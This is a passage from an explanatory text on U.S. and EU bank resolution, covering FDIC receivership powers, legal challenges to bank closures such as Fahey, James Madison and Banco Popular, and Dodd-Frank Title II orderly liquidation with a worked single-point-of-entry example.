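The FDIC can sell a bank this way because, as receiver, it holds the powers of the bank's shareholders, directors and officers. It can also transfer the bank's assets and debts without the consent of any court, any other agency or anyone who has a contract with the bank. An ordinary company would normally need its shareholders' approval to sell its whole business, and perhaps that of its lenders and landlords.

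The receiver may also repudiate a contract, generally within 180 days, if the contract is burdensome and ending it would help the receivership run in an orderly way. The other party can claim damages only for direct losses, measured at the date of the receiver's appointment, and not for lost profits or punitive damages. The U.S. Code sets a stricter rule for leases, under which the landlord gets rent only until the repudiation takes effect. The landlord of the Chemical National Bank, who won nine months' rent for empty rooms in 1896, would get nothing for those months today.

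The receiver can enforce contracts it wants to keep. Many commercial contracts let either side leave if the other becomes insolvent, but these clauses generally have no effect against the FDIC. If the bank had already broken the contract, the receiver can still prevent the other side from ending it for 90 days. Without these powers, a company that supplied the bank's software could end its contract on Friday night and prevent the bank from opening on Monday.

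Contracts such as swaps and repurchase agreements, in which banks trade risks or borrow against securities, get a much shorter stay. Under the U.S. Code, the other party must wait until 5 p.m. Eastern time on the next business day before it can end one merely because the bank has failed. After a Friday closing, the FDIC has until Monday afternoon to decide whether to transfer the contract to a sound bank. It must transfer all of the failed bank's contracts with a given party and that party's affiliates, or none of them, so it cannot hold back just the ones that are losing money. The stay is short because prices move quickly, and a firm that does not know whether its contract will continue cannot tell how much protection it needs to buy elsewhere. If the FDIC repudiates such a contract, damages can include the cost of replacing it.

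Other powers protect the value of what the receiver takes over:

- It can have lawsuits involving the bank put on hold for up to 90 days.
- It can undo certain fraudulent transfers made in the five years before its appointment.
- It can ignore agreements that do not appear properly in the bank's records. A borrower cannot avoid repaying a loan by claiming that a manager privately agreed to forget about it.
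- Courts generally cannot order it to stop its work.

Creditors who are not depositors must file their claims with the receiver by the deadline or lose them. If the receiver rejects a claim, or fails to decide within 180 days, the creditor has 60 days to take it to court, where a judge considers it afresh. As the receiver sells the assets, it pays its own expenses first. Secured creditors get the value of their collateral. Next come depositors, with the FDIC taking the place of the insured ones, then general creditors, holders of subordinated debt, and finally shareholders. Each class must be paid in full before the next gets anything. To spare uninsured depositors a long wait, the FDIC can pay them part of their money early, as an "advance dividend". This is usually 50 to 80 cents on the dollar, according to the older FDIC handbook.

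### A small failure in Georgia

Community Bank and Trust – West Georgia, based in LaGrange, was about one-twentieth the size of United Fidelity. Dodd Frank Update reported that the FDIC announced the Georgia bank's closure on Friday, 1 May 2026. The buyer, Anchor Bank of Palm Beach Gardens, Florida, took substantially all the insured deposits and some of the assets, according to the FDIC's *Bank Failures* (2026). Community Bank's three branches reopened under Anchor's ownership.

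At the end of 2025 the bank had reported assets of about $288 million and deposits of $268 million, according to Orrick InfoBytes (2026), a law firm's news service. Its reported assets exceeded its deposits by about $20 million, but the FDIC expected the failure to cost its fund $97 million, which shows that a failing bank's accounts can be badly wrong.

About $27 million of the deposits exceeded the insurance limit and did not go to Anchor. American Banker's *Georgia lender's demise marks second bank fails this year* reported that the FDIC said it might pay these depositors an advance dividend later, depending on how much the remaining assets brought in. If the FDIC's $97 million loss falls on about $241 million of insured deposits, it is losing roughly 40 cents on the dollar. Uninsured depositors rank equally with the FDIC, so by this rough calculation they would lose at the same rate,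 or about $11 million in all. To win the least-cost test, a bidder for all the deposits would have had to offer about $11 million more than a bidder for only the insured ones.

Uninsured depositors fared better at Metropolitan Capital Bank & Trust, a Chicago bank of similar size that failed in January 2026. First Independence Bank of Detroit took substantially all of the deposits, and Metropolitan's only office was due to reopen on Monday, 2 February. Orrick InfoBytes (2026) put the estimated cost to the fund at $19.7 million, about a fifth of the Georgia figure. When losses are this small, a buyer that takes on all the deposits has a smaller shortfall to cover.

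### Attracting more bidders

A weekend sale requires a buyer ready to act, and large banks have few potential buyers. In the past, the FDIC accepted bids only from insured banks that met its criteria, or from investors it had vetted in advance who could open a bank of their own. In October 2025 Hill called the criteria "too restrictive when it comes to large failures" and said the FDIC was revising its bidding process.

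That December the agency published eleven sample documents, including sale contracts, confidentiality agreements and financing terms. It also added information for nonbank buyers and for alliance bids, in which several bidders combine to buy one failed bank (ABA Banking Journal, *FDIC posts sample docs to provide clarity into marketing, sale process*, 2025). A nonbank cannot take deposits, but in an alliance it could buy the failed bank's loans while a bank took the deposits.

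The sample documents should help most when a run leaves only a few days for a sale, because bidders' lawyers can study the terms before a bank is in trouble. But the FDIC warned that the contract for a particular sale might differ from the published version.

Selling a bank in pieces could also attract smaller buyers, but it is difficult to do over a weekend. The FDIC can invite bids for individual branches, but it has to prepare the split while the bank is still open and running its own systems. The Resolution Trust Corporation, a temporary agency that dealt with failed savings institutions from 1989 to 1995, could split institutions more easily because it controlled them before it sold them.

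It is too early to tell whether the new approach will bring in different buyers. United Fidelity, the largest bank to fail since the FDIC published the documents, went to First Citizens, an established bank that had already bought much of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

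## Can a bank challenge its closure?

A bank can sue over its closure, but usually only after it has lost its business. A national bank has 30 days to sue, but the FDIC often sells the bank's branches and deposits over a weekend. The Supreme Court approved this sequence in 1947, and owners have lost most of the prominent cases since.

### Why the hearing can come second

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take anyone's property without "due process of law". This normally means officials must warn the owner and hold a hearing before they act. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed an exception for banks in *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947).

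The case began on 20 May 1946, when the federal agency that supervised savings institutions took over the Long Beach Federal Savings and Loan Association in California. The agency's conservator took possession immediately and without notice. The agency said it acted because Long Beach was operating unlawfully and unsafely and had unfit managers.

Shareholders sued on the association's behalf, alleging that the officials had acted maliciously. The agency's regulations gave Long Beach 14 days to demand a hearing. It did so, and the agency replied with a list of charges, including false records and a director's unlawful removal of a $50,000 cashier's check during an examination. The shareholders then persuaded a court to block the hearing. A three-judge panel ruled without a trial that the statute was unconstitutional, removed the conservator and returned the association to its managers.

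The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice Robert Jackson called seizing an institution before hearing from it "a drastic procedure", but wrote that supervisors had almost always worked this way because of "the impossibility of preserving credit during an investigation". News of a hearing could start a run and ruin a bank that would otherwise have survived.

Jackson also argued that Long Beach had accepted a charter under a law that let officials appoint a conservator, so it could not keep the benefits of the charter while attacking its conditions. This second argument is less convincing, because it would let Congress attach almost any condition to a charter, and no bank can operate without a charter. Justice Rutledge joined the opinion only so far as it upheld the statute.

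The Court did not decide whether the officials had acted out of malice. It said there would be remedies if supervisors destroyed an institution's credit "maliciously, wantonly, and without cause", but did not specify them. The parties were still in court in 1952, when a federal appeals court ruled on another stage of the dispute in *Home Loan Bank Board v. Mallonee*. By then the complaints included a charge that the conservatorship had caused large withdrawals.

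### Weighing the risk of a mistake

*Fahey* relied heavily on the customs of banking. In 1976 the Supreme Court set out a more general test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a case about disability benefits. To decide whether a hearing must come first, a court weighs:

- the private interest that the government's action affects
- the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it
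- the public interest, including any need to act quickly.

The small bank from earlier, with assets of 100 and equity of 10, shows how these can conflict. Suppose officials would close it by mistake 10 percent of the time without a prior hearing and 5 percent of the time with one. The hearing then saves the owners 0.5 on average, which is 5 percent of their equity of 10. But it also gives depositors time to run, and the run in the earlier example cut the bank's assets from 100 to 88. If news of the hearing raised the chance of a run by more than about 4 percentage points (0.5 / 12), the hearing would cost more than it saved. Courts don't do this calculation, and nobody knows the real probabilities. But the example shows why a bank differs from a house, which is worth about as much after a two-month hearing as before it.

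The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) applied the test to a bank closure in *James Madison Limited v. Eugene A. Ludwig* (1996). James Madison Limited owned two national banks with many doubtful loans. OCC examiners spent more than two months reviewing the banks in early 1991. On 1 May the OCC told the banks to set aside another $31.6 million for losses, which left them with a combined net worth of minus $15.8 million. The OCC let the banks propose a recovery plan, rejected it, and appointed the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC immediately began selling the banks' assets.

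The company argued that it should have had a hearing before the seizure, or at least before the sale. The court disagreed on both points. It accepted that the owners had a real interest in keeping their business, but considered this weaker than a person's interest in keeping a home, because banks operate under constant supervision. The government needed to stop further losses and to sell the banks before their assets lost more value. The managers had also had many chances to correct any mistakes by the examiners. They had responded to the ratings of their loans and submitted a written critique of the method. OCC staff from outside the examination had also checked the results.

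The court conceded that a formal hearing might have reduced the risk of error further. Its conclusion is most persuasive for a slow failure like this one, in which the OCC had been complaining about the banks' methods for at least three years. When a run brings a bank down in two days, managers have little time to point out mistakes, so the risk of error is probably highest in the most urgent closures.

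### The rules for suing

When Madison sued, no statute explained how a national bank could challenge the appointment of a receiver. The D.C. Circuit let the company use the general law on suits against federal agencies, which allowed six years to sue. In 2006, Congress shortened this to 30 days in section 191(b) of the U.S. Code's *Appointment of receiver for a national bank*. The bank must sue in either its home district or Washington, and the judge must decide "upon the merits" whether to dismiss the case or order the Comptroller to remove the receiver.

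Section 191(b) does not specify how closely the judge should examine the Comptroller's reasons. In the Madison case, the court asked whether the OCC had been "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means that it ignored important facts or gave no rational explanation. Congress wrote the same standard into the law on conservators of national banks, so judges will probably use it under section 191(b).

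This standard makes it hard to win an argument about what a bank is worth. Judges normally read only the file that the agency compiled, and they do not value the loans again. One of Madison's borrowers, who was behind on a $4 million loan, planned to offer a farm appraised at $11.9 million as security. The examiners gave the farm little weight because the appraiser had assumed that someone could build houses on it, which would have required rezoning. They told the bank to set aside $1.75 million for the loan. The D.C. Circuit accepted their decision because it found their explanation rational, and did not value the farm itself.

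A bank has a better chance if it can show that the agency acted in bad faith, because the court may then look beyond the agency's file. But it needs strong evidence. Two former officers of Madison and a consultant swore that the examiners had been hostile and seemed to have decided the outcome in advance, and the court considered this far too little.

Another obstacle is section 1821(j) of the U.S. Code, which prohibits courts from doing anything to "restrain or affect" the FDIC's work as receiver. The FDIC argued that this prevented the court from granting any of the orders Madison wanted. The D.C. Circuit replied that the section protects only a lawfully appointed receiver, and that judges can still remove one appointed unlawfully. In *Freeman v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (1995), a suit against the receiver of one of the same banks, the court had also recognized that judges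 may intervene when a receiver exceeds its legal powers.

The FDIC then asked the court to clarify its ruling, and in July 1996 the court said it had not decided whether a judge may stop the FDIC from selling a bank's assets while a challenge is pending. The question matters most for assets the FDIC keeps to sell later, because the buyer usually has the rest before a court opens on Monday.

### What a bank can still win

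Madison asked the court to remove the FDIC, restore the banks' charters, and return the unsold assets and the money from those already sold. Section 191(b) now provides only for removing the receiver and does not mention the buyer or compensation. A bank that won its case after a weekend sale would probably regain control of its legal entity, the assets the FDIC had not sold, and perhaps the proceeds of the rest. It would have few customers or employees left. Madison asked for damages as an alternative, but it lost, so the court never decided whether they were available.

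Owners who lose in court, or never sue, still have a claim to anything left over. As receiver, the FDIC has a duty to both shareholders and creditors to recover as much as it can, as quickly as it can. But shareholders are paid last, so they get nothing if the insurance fund loses money.

The Fifth Amendment also requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, and some owners have argued that even a lawful closure is such a taking. The Federal Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected such claims in *California Housing Securities v. United States* (1992) and *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States* (1994). It reasoned that people who invest in a heavily regulated bank know that the government may seize it, so they cannot expect compensation when it does.

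There seems to be no official count of how often challengers succeed. Long Beach's shareholders won in the lower court and lost on appeal, and Madison lost in both. Challengers abroad have mostly done no better. In May 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union refused to consider a challenge by the Russian bank Sberbank because the decision at issue did not directly concern the bank (*Judgment of the Court (Seventh Chamber)*, 2025). In December, the failed Latvian bank ABLV lost a case over officials' refusal to apply the special resolution rules to it (MLex, *ABLV loses ECJ appeal over Single Resolution Board's no-resolution decision*, 2025). One exception is a Swiss court's 2025 ruling that the regulator had unlawfully canceled Credit Suisse's bonds.

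These few cases can't show how often officials make mistakes. Officials may close only banks that are clearly failing, but judges who defer to an agency's valuations would also uphold some mistaken closures.

### Banco Popular

Review after the fact was tested on a much larger bank when Spain's Banco Popular failed in June 2017. Popular had assets of €147.9 billion at the end of 2016, according to *The resolution of Banco Popular*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Mesnard, Margerit and Magnus, 2017). It lost €3.5 billion in 2016, largely on property, and began looking for a buyer in April 2017. In early June, depositors withdrew huge sums.

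Three authorities had the main roles. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervised Popular and decided whether it was failing. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, decided what to do with it, and a Spanish agency called FROB carried out the sale. Mesnard and colleagues, the EU court's later judgment and the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/1246* (2017) together give the times:

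| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 June, 15:30 | Popular runs out of cash and tells the Spanish supervisor |
| By 21:30 | The ECB concludes that Popular is failing or likely to fail |
| Midnight | Deadline for bids |
| 7 June, 03:12 | Banco Santander offers €1 |
| 05:13 | The Board sends its decision to the European Commission, which approves it that day |
| 06:00 | Santander learns that it has won |
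| 07:00 | Santander signs |

The sale was signed about nine and a half hours after the ECB's finding. As in the United States, much of the work had started earlier. On 23 May the Board had hired the accounting firm Deloitte to value the bank, and on 3 June it had told FROB to start looking for a buyer. FROB approached the five banks that Popular had already invited to bid. Two declined and the ECB excluded one, which left Santander and BBVA. They saw Popular's records on 5 June, and BBVA dropped out the next day.

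The Board canceled all of Popular's shares, then converted one class of bonds into shares and canceled those too. It then converted a second class of bonds into new shares and sold these to Santander for €1. The Single Resolution Board (2017) announced that the sale protected all depositors and that Popular would operate normally as part of Santander.

Deloitte valued Popular at between minus €8.2 billion and €1.3 billion, with a best estimate of minus €2 billion. This wide range gave the owners much to dispute. Owners and creditors filed about 100 lawsuits. The General Court, the EU's lower court, took five of them as test cases and dismissed all five in June 2022, according to *The actions seeking annulment of the resolution scheme* (2022), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

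The General Court accepted that shareholders and creditors have a right to be heard, but held that hearing them first would have made the process too slow and endangered financial stability. It also ruled that a shortage of cash, on which the ECB had based its finding, was enough, and that officials did not have to prove Popular insolvent. Some owners blamed the authorities for the run. A week before the sale, Reuters had reported that the Board's chair had warned EU officials that Popular might have to be wound down. The court found no proof that the Board or the Commission had leaked confidential information, or that a leak had caused the crisis.

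An investor called Aeris Invest sued in September 2017, when it had only a heavily redacted version of the Board's decision. The Board did not publish fuller versions until 2018. The General Court later obtained the complete text but removed it from the file without showing it to Aeris. The Court of Justice dismissed Aeris's appeal in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 4 October 2024*. It held, among other things, that Aeris had not shown that the secrecy prevented it from defending its rights, though this is hard to show without having read the withheld passages.

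Santander had asked the judges to uphold the sale even if Aeris won. The judges did not need to rule on that request, but it shows how little Aeris could have gained by then. More than seven years had passed since the sale, and Santander had taken over all of Popular's rights and obligations in 2018.

Claims for compensation have not done much better. EU law entitles owners and creditors to compensation if resolution leaves them worse off than ordinary insolvency would have. Deloitte made that comparison in 2018, and the Single Resolution Board decided to pay nothing. The General Court upheld that decision on 22 November 2023, Agence Europe reported. The court also rejected complaints about Deloitte's independence, according to the Board. Four Spanish companies have since withdrawn their challenges to the resolution, MLex reported in *Spanish companies withdraw EU challenges to Banco Popular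 resolution* (2025).

Other investors sued over the information Popular had given them when they bought its shares and bonds. *Banco Popular* (2025), another press release from the Court of Justice, explains that only those who sued before the resolution can pursue Santander. In September 2026, Spain's Supreme Court ruled that the insurer Chubb does not have to compensate shareholders. Santander is now the only party from which they might recover money, according to *El Santander, única vía para que los accionistas del Banco Popular recuperen* (Segovia, 2026).

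### Is a later hearing worth having?

One criticism is that a hearing means little if the judge can't undo what the government did. Popular's owners spent years in court, but no ruling could realistically have given them back their bank. In the Madison case, the D.C. Circuit similarly objected to making shareholders "wait on the sidelines" while the FDIC liquidated a bank it might have had no right to seize.

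The usual reply is that shareholders own a financial asset, so money can make up for losing it. A court can leave the sale alone and order the government to pay what the shares were worth. This is a good argument in principle, and having to pay would also give officials a reason to be careful. But it works only if wronged owners can get paid, which is doubtful in the United States. Section 191(b) does not provide for damages, takings claims have failed, and the Supreme Court never said what remedies it had in mind in *Fahey*.

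The EU has a compensation fund, but it pays owners only if they would have done better in an ordinary insolvency. Suppose officials close the small bank by mistake while its depositors are calm, and the owners lose equity of 10. If selling the assets quickly would have raised only 88, the owners would have got nothing in insolvency either, so the fund owes them nothing. That is fair if an unstoppable run had already begun, but not if the bank would have survived. Once officials have closed the bank, nobody can observe whether it would have survived.

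Compensating owners can also interfere with the sale if the buyer has to pay. The Court of Justice blocked the later lawsuits against Santander partly because they could have undermined the valuation on which the resolution was based. Buyers would presumably offer less for a failing bank if they expected unlimited claims of this kind.

A court can review a seizure quickly before it happens. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, if a financial company does not consent to receivership, judges have 24 hours to examine the government's case before the receivership begins.

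## How does the Dodd-Frank Act provide for closing a whole financial group?

Until 2010, the FDIC could close a failing bank but not the company that owned it. A large financial group usually has a holding company at the top, which owns an insured bank, a securities firm and many other subsidiaries, some abroad. If such a group failed, the FDIC took over the bank, but the holding company went to bankruptcy court. The securities firm went through a separate process for protecting its customers, and state officials dealt with any insurer.

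In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and credit markets froze. Officials had no power to take Lehman over as they would a failed bank, so the alternative to bankruptcy was a bailout. Zhang (2026), in *Too Scared to Use*, recounts that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent $12.9 billion to Bear Stearns, another investment bank, in March 2008. The New York Fed later made $37.8 billion in cash available to the insurer AIG, which had almost $1 trillion in assets, and the government added $40 billion in capital. AIG and most of the other rescued firms repaid the money, but the rescues angered voters.

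Congress created the orderly liquidation authority in Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act to give officials the additional option of FDIC receivership. The Stanford law professor Kenneth Scott, in *Dodd-Frank* (2012), traced the law to the view, "correct or not", that Lehman's failure was a disaster because nobody could seize the firm the way regulators can seize a bank. Officials have never used the power, so only the statute and the FDIC's plans show how it would work.

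### Three approvals and a judge

Title II covers bank holding companies, other firms that the Federal Reserve supervises, and companies that earn at least 85 percent of their revenue from financial activities. Insured banks still go through the ordinary process for failed banks, and state law still governs the liquidation of insurers. According to the FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024), officials don't list companies in advance but decide whether to use Title II when a company is close to failure. Bankruptcy remains the normal process.

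Receivership requires three approvals, which officials call the "three keys". For a banking group, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's serving governors and two-thirds of the FDIC's serving directors must vote to recommend it. With full boards of seven and five, that means five governors and four directors. If the group's largest American subsidiary is a securities firm, the Securities and Exchange Commission votes instead of the FDIC. If it is an insurer, the director of the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office takes the FDIC's place. The recommendation must explain why bankruptcy would be unsuitable and assess the chances of a private rescue.

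The Treasury Secretary holds the third key. After consulting the President, the Secretary must make seven findings, which the U.S. Code sets out:

| What the Secretary must find | Can a judge review it? |
|---|---|
| The company is in default or in danger of default | Yes |
| It meets the legal definition of a financial company | Yes |
| Its failure under ordinary law would seriously harm U.S. financial stability | No |
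| No viable private alternative would prevent the default | No |
| The effect on creditors, shareholders and others is appropriate, given the effect on financial stability | No |
| Action under Title II would avoid or reduce the harm, considering its cost to the Treasury and whether it would encourage excessive risk-taking | No |
| A regulator has ordered the company to convert any convertible debt that is subject to such an order | No |

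A company is in danger of default if, for example, it is likely to be unable to pay its debts. Officials can therefore act before it misses a payment, as they can with banks.

The Secretary then notifies the company. If its board consents, the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver without going to court. If the board refuses, the Secretary files a sealed petition with the federal district court in Washington, and the judge holds a confidential hearing where the company can oppose the petition. The company's creditors get no notice. Anyone who recklessly reveals the case faces a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

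The judge has 24 hours to decide whether the Secretary's first two findings were "arbitrary and capricious", the same lenient standard that James Madison Limited faced:

- If the judge upholds the findings, the Secretary may appoint the FDIC.
- If the judge rejects them, the judge must immediately give written reasons, and the Secretary can correct the petition and file it again.
- If the judge has not ruled when the 24 hours end, the petition succeeds by operation of law. This means that the statute itself grants it, and the liquidation begins automatically.

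The company has 30 days to appeal. The appeals court considers the same two findings, and no court may suspend the receivership in the meantime.

The FDIC would ideally become receiver late on a Friday afternoon, just after American markets close. If the board refused to consent, the Secretary would have to file the petition by Thursday afternoon to be sure of a Friday appointment, or file on Friday and risk losing up to a day of the weekend.

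### A duty to liquidate

As receiver for a financial company, the FDIC has much the same powers as it has over a failed bank. It can also set up a bridge financial company, which resembles a bridge bank but can own a whole group. If the Treasury Secretary agrees, the FDIC can also appoint itself receiver of certain failing subsidiaries.

Title II is harder on managers. The FDIC must remove those responsible for the company's condition. It can recover two years' pay from senior executives and directors who were substantially responsible for the failure, and the two-year limit doesn't apply in cases of fraud. Regulators can ban them from the financial industry for at least two years, but only if they profited from misconduct that contributed to the failure and involved dishonesty or a willful or continuing disregard for the company's safety.

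Under the U.S. Code, every company in a Title II receivership "shall be liquidated", so the FDIC can't rehabilitate it. Nobody may use taxpayers' money to prevent the liquidation. But the requirement covers only the company in receivership, which need not be the whole group. The FDIC can liquidate the parent company while its subsidiaries keep operating under a new owner.

The receivership lasts up to three years. The FDIC can extend it by one year if its chair certifies to Congress that this is necessary to get more for the assets and to protect financial stability. It can add another year if the Treasury Secretary agrees. After that, it can extend the receivership only to finish lawsuits. These limits are tight compared with the almost 17 years the FDIC spent on Citizens National Bank.

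### Borrowing and repayment

A group can own plenty of assets and still run out of cash. Title II therefore lets the FDIC borrow from the Treasury through the Orderly Liquidation Fund, once the Treasury Secretary accepts its liquidation plan.

For the first 30 days, the FDIC can borrow up to 10 percent of the company's total consolidated assets, as shown in its latest financial statement. For a group with $1 trillion in assets, that is $100 billion. The limit then changes to 90 percent of the fair value of the assets available for repayment, though the FDIC can switch to it sooner if it has finished the valuation. If it finds that $600 billion in assets is available, it can borrow up to $540 billion in total.

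Under the 90 percent limit, the assets in the example could bring 10 percent less than expected and still repay the loan, ignoring interest. The earlier limit depends on the company's own accounts, which may be badly wrong, but it lets the FDIC borrow before anyone has had time to value a huge group. The FDIC must agree on a repayment schedule with the Treasury before it can borrow under the 90 percent limit. It also pays interest above the Treasury's own borrowing rate.

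If the assets do not cover the loan, the financial industry must repay the rest. The FDIC first recovers money from creditors who were paid more than they would have received in the liquidation, unless the payments were essential to keep operations going. It then charges other large financial firms, including bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. Larger and riskier firms pay a higher rate. The FDIC must charge enough to repay the Treasury within 60 months, unless the Secretary allows more time to protect the financial system.

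The statute provides that taxpayers will "bear no losses". That is credible if one group fails and the rest of the industry is healthy. If many large firms are in trouble at once, the survivors may struggle to pay, and charging them could make the crisis worse. The law lets the FDIC charge less in bad times and more in good times, but the Treasury would then wait longer to be repaid.

### Single point of entry

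The FDIC's preferred strategy, which it calls "single point of entry", is to put only the parent company into receivership and keep its subsidiaries open. This is meant to make the parent's shareholders and lenders absorb the subsidiaries' losses, so that depositors and trading partners have no reason to run.

Suppose that a group has assets of 1,000 and its subsidiaries owe 780 to depositors and other outsiders. The parent has equity of 100 and long-term debt of 120. The subsidiaries then lose 130:

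| | Before the loss | After the loss | In the successor company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 1,000 | 870 | 870 |
| Subsidiaries' debts to outsiders | 780 | 780 | 780 |
| Parent's long-term debt | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Equity | 100 | −30 | 90 |

The FDIC becomes receiver of the parent, sets up a bridge financial company and transfers the subsidiaries to it. The parent's shares and long-term debt stay in the receivership. The new company therefore owns a group worth 870 − 780 = 90 and owes none of the 120.

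The old shareholders rank last and lose their entire 100. The lenders have claims of 120 against a value of 90, so they lose 30. The remaining 90 of their debt becomes equity in the successor, so they now own the group. They recover 75 cents on the dollar, and the subsidiaries' depositors and other creditors lose nothing.

The subsidiaries also need enough capital to keep operating. Suppose the parent had put the 220 it raised into them, 150 as shares and 70 as loans. The loss of 130 would reduce their capital from 150 to 20. If the bridge company then cancels the 70 they owe it, their capital rises to 90. This requires no new money, because the parent had already supplied the 70 as loans.

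The transfer can happen over a weekend, but the exchange of debt for shares takes longer because someone has to value the group first. The FDIC expects the whole process to take nine months or more. If the loss turns out to be 150, the lenders' new shares will be worth 70 instead of 90.

Under this strategy, the parent's 220 can cover losses of only 160 if the subsidiaries need capital of at least 60 before others will deal with them. If the loss were larger, the FDIC might have to put some subsidiaries into separate proceedings, and the group would start to break up as it would have before 2010.

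A Federal Reserve rule that took effect in 2017 requires the parent companies of the eight American global systemically important banks, whose failure would do the most damage, to issue minimum amounts of long-term debt. The rule also bars these parent companies from borrowing short-term from outsiders and limits their derivatives contracts, because such creditors could pull out during a crisis. Other rules require contracts such as swaps to include a stay, so that trading partners can't all end their contracts at once.

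### Is a secret 24-hour review constitutional?

Legal criticism of Title II focuses on the 24 hours the judge has for review. Merrill (2013), in *Constitutional Problems Associated with Dodd-Frank Title II*, told a House committee that the review was too short and narrow to count as a fair hearing. Creditors and employees are not notified of it, and the company gets no fuller hearing later. He accepted that officials may seize property first in an emergency, but argued that the owner must get a real hearing promptly afterwards.

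He also objected that Title II made federal judges approve a decision they could barely examine, although the Constitution gives them the power to decide cases. And he thought the threat of prison for disclosing a true fact about a court case violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

The comparison with banks strengthens his main point. A national bank can get a decision on the merits after its closure. For financial companies under Title II, Congress added a court hearing before the receivership, but in exchange it limited later review to an appeal on two of the seven findings.

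Merrill proposed returning to the House of Representatives' version of the bill. Officials would appoint the receiver on their own authority, and anyone affected could challenge the appointment in court, with no limit on the issues or the time. He conceded that a judge would probably be reluctant to undo a receivership already under way, but thought the prospect of full review would make officials more careful. He and Margaret Merrill set out the constitutional case at length in *Dodd-Frank Orderly Liquidation Authority* (2014).

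Other scholars are less worried. Mondaq's *Will Dodd-Frank Act End Up in Supreme Court* cites a 2011 article in which Douglas Baird and Edward Morrison found possible constitutional objections unpersuasive. *Fahey* is probably the best support for their view, since a public hearing could start a run on a securities firm as it could on a bank. But the *Fahey* court also relied on the conditions attached to a federal charter, which many financial companies don't have.

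The courts have not settled whether Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act is constitutional. The State National Bank of Big Spring, Texas, challenged several parts of the Act, and eleven states joined the case to challenge Title II. Two of their attorneys general argued that the title violated the separation of powers, due process and the guarantee of uniform bankruptcy laws, according to American Banker's *'Orderly Liquidation' Harms Rights of Creditors and Investors*. Judge Ellen Huvelle dismissed the suit in *State National Bank of Big Spring et al v. Geithner et al* (2013).

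In July 2015 the D.C. Circuit revived some of the bank's other claims but not the states' challenge to Title II. It ruled that the states lacked standing (a sufficient stake in the dispute) and had sued too early, according to Justia's *State Nat'l Bank of Big Spring v. Lew* (2015). The law firm Holland & Knight (2015) noted that the states could sue again if the government used its Title II power and injured them.

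The first serious test may therefore come during a financial crisis. A company that opposes receivership could raise every constitutional objection at once, before a judge who has one day to rule. Merrill warned that this could cause the delay Congress wanted to avoid.

### Moral hazard and foreign authorities

Another objection is that Title II creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the losses. In the example, outsiders lent the subsidiaries 780 and lost nothing. If lenders expect this, they have little reason to check whether the group is safe, and may charge it too little interest.

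The reply is that the parent's lenders have more reason to check. They know their 120 will absorb losses after the shareholders' 100, and they can't withdraw it overnight as depositors can. Regulators also limit how much of this debt the largest banks can hold in one another, so that one bank's failure does less damage to the rest. This answer is reasonable as long as lenders believe officials will impose the losses.

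Title II requires the FDIC to coordinate with foreign authorities "to the maximum extent possible", but American law can't make those authorities cooperate. A British supervisor who doubts that an American parent will support its British subsidiary may stop the subsidiary from sending money abroad. This protects local creditors but leaves less money for the rest of the group.

American and foreign authorities try to build trust before a crisis by meeting regularly to plan for each large bank. Some foreign regulators also require American groups to keep loss-absorbing resources in their local subsidiaries. This makes a foreign supervisor less likely to block transfers in a crisis, but money committed to London is harder to use if the losses occur in New York. The swap contracts were an easier problem. A foreign court might have ignored the stay in Title II, so the largest groups wrote similar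 terms into the contracts themselves.

### Would bankruptcy, or more capital, be better?

Some critics would rather amend bankruptcy law. Before the crisis, Congress had exempted swaps and repurchase agreements from the bankruptcy stay, so the other parties could end their contracts and collect their money as soon as a firm got into trouble. The draft article attached to Merrill's testimony suggests that this contributed to Lehman's collapse. It cites proposals to end the exemption, and a 2012 book by Scott and John Taylor that calls for a special bankruptcy chapter for the largest financial firms. Creditors would have a court and public rules, and would depend less on officials' discretion.

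A group could also use single point of entry in bankruptcy. The eight largest American groups have all adopted it in their resolution plans, which must show how they could fail under ordinary bankruptcy law. The main difficulty is cash, because a bankrupt group would have to find private lenders during a panic or already hold enough money to get through it, while the FDIC could borrow from the Treasury. The FDIC expects access to cash to be a key factor in choosing between bankruptcy and Title II. When repeal of Title II looked possible, Credit Slips' *Dodd-Frank and the New Order* (2017) objected that nobody had a real plan for what would come after it.

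Requiring more equity would be simpler. If the parent in the example had raised its whole 220 from shareholders, the loss of 130 would have left it with equity of 90 and no long-term debt. The successor company ends up in the same position, but the group would have reached it without a receiver, a secret hearing or a Treasury loan. In their draft, the Merrills mention higher capital requirements as an alternative, along with breaking up the largest firms, and blame the financial industry's opposition for the failure of both ideas. They accept that more capital would make financial firms less profitable, but suggest that it might be worthwhile.

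### A power that nobody has used

Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chair, admitted in 2024 that his agency had never carried out an orderly resolution of one of the largest American banks. Until it did, he said, "there will be questions as to whether it can be done" (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). In June 2026 Zhang still described Title II as untested.

Zhang thinks the problem will persist because an official who tries a new procedure during a panic risks a recession if it goes wrong, while a bailout has worked before. Zhang also argues that Title II deals with one company at a time. In a general panic, the creditors of every group need reassurance, and putting one group into receivership does nothing to reassure the creditors of the others. Officials chose other emergency measures when several large banks failed in 2023. A critic argued in American Banker's *The FDIC's resolution plan for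 failed megabanks is an empty promise* that that year's rescues showed governments had not kept their promise to end bailouts.

Zhang proposes extending the regime to somewhat smaller institutions, so that officials can practice where a mistake would do less harm. The idea makes sense, because practice has served the FDIC well with small banks, but regional banking groups may not offer the right kind of practice. The FDIC notes that nearly all of a regional group's business is usually inside its insured bank. The agency would generally rather close that bank in the ordinary way and leave the parent to bankruptcy court, and neither step would test single point of entry.

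## What is in a living will, and who checks it?

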